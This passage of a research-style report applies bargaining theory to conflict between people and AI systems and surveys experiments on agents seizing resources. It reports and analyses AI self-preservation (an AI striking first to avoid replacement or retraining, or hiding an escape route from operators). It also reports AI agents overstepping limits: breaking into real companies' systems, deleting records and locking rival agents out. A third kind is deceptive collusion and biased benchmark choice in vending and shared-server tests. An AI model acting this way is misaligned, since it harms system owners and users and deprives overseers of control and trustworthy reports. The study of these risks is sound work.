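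Powell shows that this changes if a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. The two sides fight if bargaining reaches that point, the stronger side still wants more, and both are patient enough. Ana's fifth field caused such a jump on the water board by giving her complete control of every vote, so a board member who foresaw this would have had reason to stop her from getting it.

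### People and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply these ideas to people and AI systems with conflicting goals. They consider systems of roughly human ability, which might win a conflict but couldn't count on it. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
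| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack by people can mean shutting an AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and an attack by AI means anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Attacking gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. As in the farmers' prisoner's dilemma, this can happen even if neither side wants the other to do badly.

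Salib and Goldstein give a legal reason for the conflict. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. An owner has reason to replace a system that uses computing power for its own goals, and the police and courts would support the owner. The owner gets most of the benefit from shutting the system down, but everyone shares the risk that it will fight back.

The result depends on the payoffs they chose. They assume that attack has the advantage and that each side would try to disempower the other permanently, since a half-finished attack invites revenge. They acknowledge that under other assumptions, mutual peace could also be stable. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that builds on the model, reports that almost nobody else has formally modelled strategic dealings between people and artificial general intelligence, so there is little to compare the model with.

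The table also leaves out the future, so it can't represent growth. Salib and Goldstein treat growth separately, as a "Thucydides Trap", named after the ancient historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of rising Athens. If people are stronger than AI now but expect it to overtake them, they have a reason to attack early. They are then in Ben's position, and even peaceful growth by AI can provoke them.

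An AI system is in Ben's position if it expects its owner to replace it next month with a more obedient model, because it is about to lose whatever strength it has. With the numbers from the stream, a 10% chance of winning makes fighting worth 0.8, which is more than nothing. A permanent 8% share would be worth the same, but the owner would have to keep giving it that share after the system had lost its chance to fight. So even a weak system may attack, provided it has goals its replacement wouldn't pursue and cares what happens after it is gone.

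### Whether trade can keep the peace

One proposal is to give AI systems basic protections, such as a ban on deleting them. Salib and Goldstein show that this can work in their model. If the ban leaves an AI system with 1,500 while its owners exploit it, the system prefers obeying to a fight worth 1,000, and people get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such protection is enough, because the system needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which adds up to more than 4,000. People would also gain by withdrawing the protection later, so AI systems would have little reason to trust it.

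Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to destroy humanity would be useless, because nobody could enforce it after a breach. But people and AI systems could trade a vaccine for computing power, and then trade again. In the paper's example, every trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. This answers Fearon's point about the gunslingers by making peace worth more than killing, even though the survivor would still face no punishment.

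Several assumptions help the argument along:

- **The future counts as much as the present.** Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, endless trade at 3 a time is worth only 300. It exceeds 5,000 only if the factor is above 0.9994, and below that no number of trades is enough.
- **An attacker loses what it earned before.** In their three-round illustration, a player who has earned 8 from trade ends with a total of 10 if it attacks in the last round and 12 if it trades. If it could keep the 8, attacking would leave it with 18.
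- **The prize doesn't grow.** The value of an attack stays at 5,000 however rich trade makes the other side, and the winner can't put what it seizes to productive use.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even if trade is worth more than conquest, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Even a small suspicion can be enough to make attacking the better choice. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 and an AI system thinks there is a 10% chance that people will attack, trading is worth 0.9 × 5,100 = 4,590 to the system, while attacking is worth 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 4,600. If trade is worth 6,000, the system attacks only if it thinks the chance is above 50%. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than conquest to remove the motive for a pre-emptive attack.

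Some evidence suggests that trade makes conflict among people less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as to conflict. But in their example of trade with an AI system, people pay with computing power, which can make the system stronger. Small payments may be safe if each adds only a little to the system's strength, but they are dangerous if one lets it cross a threshold, such as being able to run enough copies of itself to escape human control.

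Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain a system that could win while losing almost nothing and no longer needed anything from people. To keep systems from reaching that point, they would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, could not invest in weapons, and might have to report how they used their computing power. The penalty for breaking a rule would depend on how much the violation helped the system gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

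### States that fear another state's AI

The same reasoning applies when the rivals are states and one of them grows through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider a race to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the argument, a state that builds such a system can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and if it loses control, the system may threaten every state. Rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, for instance with cyberattacks.

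Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side strikes first because the other could still retaliate. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which comes after an attack, sabotage is useful only before an AI project succeeds, so rivals have to notice the project in time and be able to stop it.

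*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's work to the same race and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of commitment problems. A leading state could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it had the system. The post calls this a risk of pre-emptive war, but in this report's terms the attack would be preventive, because the rivals fear a later shift in power rather than an imminent attack.

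*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics of the proposal. It restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. On this view, capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work. If sabotage only delayed a project, rivals would have to repeat it, which is the difficulty Leventoğlu and Slantchev find in preventive war.

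Sabotage can also be worthwhile when war would not be, if the attacker loses little by it. Suppose Ben's chance of winning will fall only from 70% to 65%. Waiting is then worth at least 1 + 7.2 × 0.65 = 5.68 to him, so he doesn't start a war, which is worth 5.6. But if he can wreck Ana's tanks and delay the shift by a year, he can expect 1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04, minus whatever he loses by the sabotage. As long as Ana doesn't hit back, sabotage is worthwhile whenever that loss is less than about 0.36. Sabotage destroys less than a war would, but Ben has reason to use it against much smaller gains by Ana.

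### Slower growth, openness and believable promises

Slowing the shift can prevent an attack even if its final size stays the same. If Ben's chance of winning falls from 70% to 30% in one year, he attacks. If it falls in seven equal yearly steps, Ana can keep the peace by giving him just enough water each year to stop him fighting. His share starts at about 97% and falls each year until it settles at 24%. Over the whole period the stream is worth 4.4 to her, compared with 2.4 if he attacks at the start. Similarly, a developer or state that expands its AI gradually may have time to compensate those who fear it.

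Making a fight more destructive helps too. If fighting destroyed 60% of the stream's value, Ben would expect only 2.8 from attacking now, and Ana could always believably promise him more. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could prepare to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI systems badly while people could still use ordinary computers. They also point out that even an unreliable off switch makes attacking people riskier. But each of these measures is also a weapon that an AI system might strike early to disable.

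Openness works best against wars that start from a mistake about who is stronger. Fearon describes how Russia refused to compromise with Japan before their 1904 war because Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct this mistake without revealing how it planned to fight, which would have made winning harder. An AI system that had found a way to escape its operators' control would have the same reason to stay silent, since they would block the route if they learned of it. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems partly because secrecy makes such mistakes more likely.

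But openness can also make an attack more likely. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Similarly, people would be more likely to attack an AI system if they learned for certain that it would soon be able to overpower them and had goals they could not accept.

The remaining option is to make promises believable. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights to AI systems while the systems are still too weak to be dangerous. People could instead make such systems work for them, so giving up that option would show that they intend to cooperate later. People might regret the decision, but Salib and Goldstein reply that people could still unite to override the rights after a frightening incident. That possibility makes early rights safer for people, but it gives AI systems less reason to rely on those rights.

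### Where states are a poor guide

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player and all people as another. That may be reasonable for copies of one system, but systems with different goals might not act together, and some might side with people against the rest. People don't always act as one player either, since a single company can decide to shut down a system without asking those who would suffer if it fought back.

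Developers at least try to shape an AI system's goals, which no state can do with its rival. A system that doesn't mind its developers replacing it has no reason to strike first, however quickly its position is getting worse. Developers can also run tests on copies of a system, which no state can do with a foreign government. But if a system already has goals it wants to keep, Salib and Goldstein count retraining it as one form of attack.

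The speed of a shift in power may matter most. If large, rapid shifts between national economies are as rare as Monteiro and Debs report, wars caused by them should also be rare. But an AI system could copy itself much faster than a country can build factories. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to reproduce or improve themselves because a sudden jump in their power could make both sides' earlier promises worthless.

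## What trained agents do when they can gain at others' expense

In models of conflict, the modeler chooses the payoffs. Experimenters can instead train agents, or give existing agents a task, and see whether they take from others. These experiments work best when one agent's gain and another's loss can be observed separately. The 2022 grids contained nothing to take. The grids with a bystander showed the bystander's loss, but not whether helping the user required that loss.

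### Gatherers that can remove their rivals

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two agents in a simple video game in which they collect apples. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a delay. The agents can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect more apples while the rival is gone.

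The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after being hit, and counted how often the agents fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

A rough calculation shows why scarcity makes firing at a rival worthwhile. Suppose aiming and firing takes 4 steps and removes the rival for 25 steps. If an agent can pick an apple at every step, it loses four apples by firing and gains nothing. If the whole patch yields one apple every five steps and the two agents share them equally, the agent loses 0.4 apples by firing, then collects five apples in the next 25 steps instead of 2.5.

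This is seizure by any baseline, since a player who is out of the game can do nothing. The agents were not told to attack or rewarded for attacking. Scarce apples and a beam were enough to produce the attacks, and the agents needed no theory of what their rivals wanted, much as the stronger pendulum held the weaker one down without planning to. The attacks also did more than transfer apples to the attackers. When Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones, the results formed a prisoner's dilemma, so two aggressive agents did worse than two peaceful ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which reuses the game with strategies written by language models, notes that aggression wastes time and lowers the total harvest.

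### Scoring power and harm separately

Pan and colleagues' 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark consists of 134 text-based games in which the player chooses between written options. One score adds up the agent's power, counting money, physical energy, social influence and influence on other characters' well-being. Another, called disutility, counts the scenes in which the agent's choice makes other characters worse off.

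Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran several agents on ten of the games. They set the scores of an agent that chooses at random to 100:

| Agent | Share of available points | Power | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained to score points | 30% | 164 | 177 |
| Trained to score points, with a penalty for harm and power | 28% | 106 | 106 |
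| Small language model, given the goals in its prompt | 13% | 101 | 98 |

Training on points alone raised both power and harm. Some of the rise may come from longer playthroughs, because an agent that survives longer has more chances to gain power or hurt somebody. But the agent with the penalty scored nearly as many points with far less power and harm, so most of the increase wasn't needed to score well.

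The two totals don't show that the agent gained power by harming others, since it could earn money in one scene and insult somebody in the next. The penalty covered power and harm together, so the comparison also can't show whether an agent could have kept the power without doing the harm. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents towards or away from particular behaviours, they found that power-seeking tended to rise and fall with killing and stealing. Deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the stories.

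### Vending machines at the same location

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gives language models $500 and has them run a simulated vending business for a year. In the version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. TechFeed reports that they can email, trade with and pay one another, and that Andon Labs judges them only on their final bank balance.

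Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). It also raised its price for Kit Kats by 75% when a rival ran short of them. In a later contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report, writes that the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

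Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day from three machines, always choose the cheapest, and each bottle costs the seller $1.50. At the agreed price, each machine sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. After the cut, Sol sells all 90 and makes $57.60, while the other two make nothing. Sol could take the same sales with an honest price cut, but the false agreement kept its rivals' prices high and easy to undercut.

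Whether these are seizures depends on the baseline and on whose loss we count. A cartel lets all the sellers grow, but leaves customers with less money than they would have if the sellers competed. A seller that breaks the cartel takes sales from the other sellers and saves each customer a cent. A seller that raises the price of Kit Kats exploits a rival's shortage but hasn't necessarily caused it.

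Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another case, in which Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it as a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This is power over a rival, and like Ana's open gate, it could be valuable even before anyone used it.

The prompt and the setting explain part of this behaviour, since the models were instructed to do whatever it takes and their machines often competed for the same sales. But models in the same contest behaved differently, which suggests that their training matters too. Fable 5 was the only one to initiate price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models but also performed worse.

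Models that treated rivals worse didn't always make more money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in the July 2026 contests, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model, Sol, broke two, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. With so few runs, we can't tell whether breaking truces helped or hurt Opus 5.

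Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler experiment that isolates the effect of the market. Three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs played a pricing game, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

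### One server and three sets of instructions

Every model in the vending contests could make money at once, but Anthropic also tested agents that couldn't all complete their tasks. Three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other.

All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They killed one another's processes, disabled accounts and disguised their own programs as somebody else's. This is a clear case of seizure, because an agent that locks out the other two gains control of the machine by removing theirs. It also resembles a security dilemma, because each agent treated another's ordinary work on a conflicting task as an attack.

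The experimenters ran 120 episodes for each model and recorded whether each ended by force, in a truce, or with all but one agent giving up. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of these truces came only after one agent had locked out the others and then let them back in. So the conflicting instructions and shared machine explain why fights began, but how they ended also depended on the model.

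In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the programs' speed and let the winner keep the codebase. The agent using the language Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. Two users lost their say over the program because their agents had agreed to these terms, without anyone having to lock them out.

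### When the group loses and nobody takes

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share a nightly budget of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure text. The budget never covers everyone's jobs. In one scenario, four researchers need 288 million tokens and have 100 million. Each agent can start and stop its own researcher's jobs, and can also stop other researchers' jobs.

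In the experiments, teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent that served everybody achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% for teams and 32% for the single agent.

Interference, meaning stopping or shrinking another person's job without consent, wasn't the main reason teams did badly. Opus 5 never interfered and Sonnet 5 did so about 0.6 times per episode, yet both teams did badly. GPT and Qwen agents interfered 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, and episodes with interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. This doesn't prove that interference helped, because agents that interfere are also active, and in larger teams many agents did nothing at all. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

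An agent that refuses to take anything from anyone can leave the person with the greater need worse off, which is the opposite problem to seizure. This happened in a clinic with a full calendar, where an agent had to move and rebook someone's routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient in time. Among the urgent patients that Opus 5 agents failed to book in time, 57% to 75% were given a later day because the agents didn't move a routine booking. Instructions that included a rule against such alternatives raised the share of cases in which both patients got suitable appointments from 70.5% to 95.3%.

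Other apparent seizures came from poor communication. When agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, between 65% and 77% of episodes included an edit that contradicted one user's explicit request. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that made agents read their messages before completing an order. Opus 5 then preserved the request in 73% of its reruns, compared with 46% without the check.

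Agents can also waste a resource because they all think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents a choice between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to the larger service and left the smaller one idle. When each agent saw a different number, nine groups completed all eight jobs. Anthropic saw a more extreme case in which agents flooded a shared job queue with up to 30 requests a second each. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. All the agents lost access, rather than some gaining it at the others' expense.

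### Empowerment at a login page

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed a way to estimate how much control a language model has, using records of what it did. They trained a network to predict a later situation from the current one, both with and without the model's action as an input. The more the action improves the prediction, the higher the estimate. On three of four kinds of website, models with higher estimates tended to do better at their tasks, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.94.

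For a test of power-seeking, they took an online shop's administration site and removed the automatic login. To do its task, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, and entering invalid ones scored −0.09. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.)

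The agent's own power grew when it logged in, which it had to do to finish the task. The login also gave it power over the shop, but the estimate doesn't measure what the shop's owner could do before or after. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. One model scored highly on a set of web tasks partly because 40% of its runs ended up on real websites outside the test.

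The estimate also depends on what the agent does rather than everything it could do. If an agent always took the same action in a given situation, knowing the action would add nothing to the prediction. A more capable model that logged in every time could therefore score zero at that step, no matter how much access logging in gave it.

### Breaking into real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, released by Anthropic in September 2026, examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

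In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Judged by their effects, both cases count as seizure, because the models gained access and the owners lost control over who could see or change their data.

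Anthropic attributes the behaviour to *recklessness*, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm, and to *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence to justify continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When the investigators reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. They found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to evade oversight and no coordination with other agents.

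An agent can seek power without having a further goal, because instrumental convergence is a claim about means. Mythos 5 tried to get money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service and moved on. An agent that sought power more generally would have had reason to keep collecting money and access beyond what the next step required, but Anthropic reports that the models never departed from the exercise. The evidence therefore fits recklessness, with some small-scale power-seeking for the task, better than it fits general power-seeking.

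The results also depend on the task. The exercises asked the models to break into something, and none of the prompts stated which systems were off limits. Anthropic's earlier work on *agentic misalignment* found that models generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals but chose harm over failure when the scenario left them no other way. The equivalent in the workshop example would be removing the option to build a generator. Such a test can show that an agent will take from others when it can't build, but not which it would choose if it could do both.

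One limitation of the assessment is that Anthropic was judging its own models. The company has arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

### Agents stronger than their rivals

A model that behaves well in one test may behave badly in another. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce with copies of itself on the shared machine. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

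A simulated test is also hard to interpret when agents can tell it is simulated. In the recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings weren't real. Such agents might stop if the systems were real, but Mythos 5 had stated the same thing while attacking real systems. According to Gay Pages, Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.6 behaved as it did partly because it had worked out that it was in a simulation.

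More capable agents would also face different choices. In the contest over the shared machine, the agents were copies of one model with similar access, so each could expect the others to retaliate. In the vending contests, no model could permanently take over the whole market. An agent that keeps truces only because its rivals could retaliate would look cooperative in these experiments, but might break them once it was strong enough to win.
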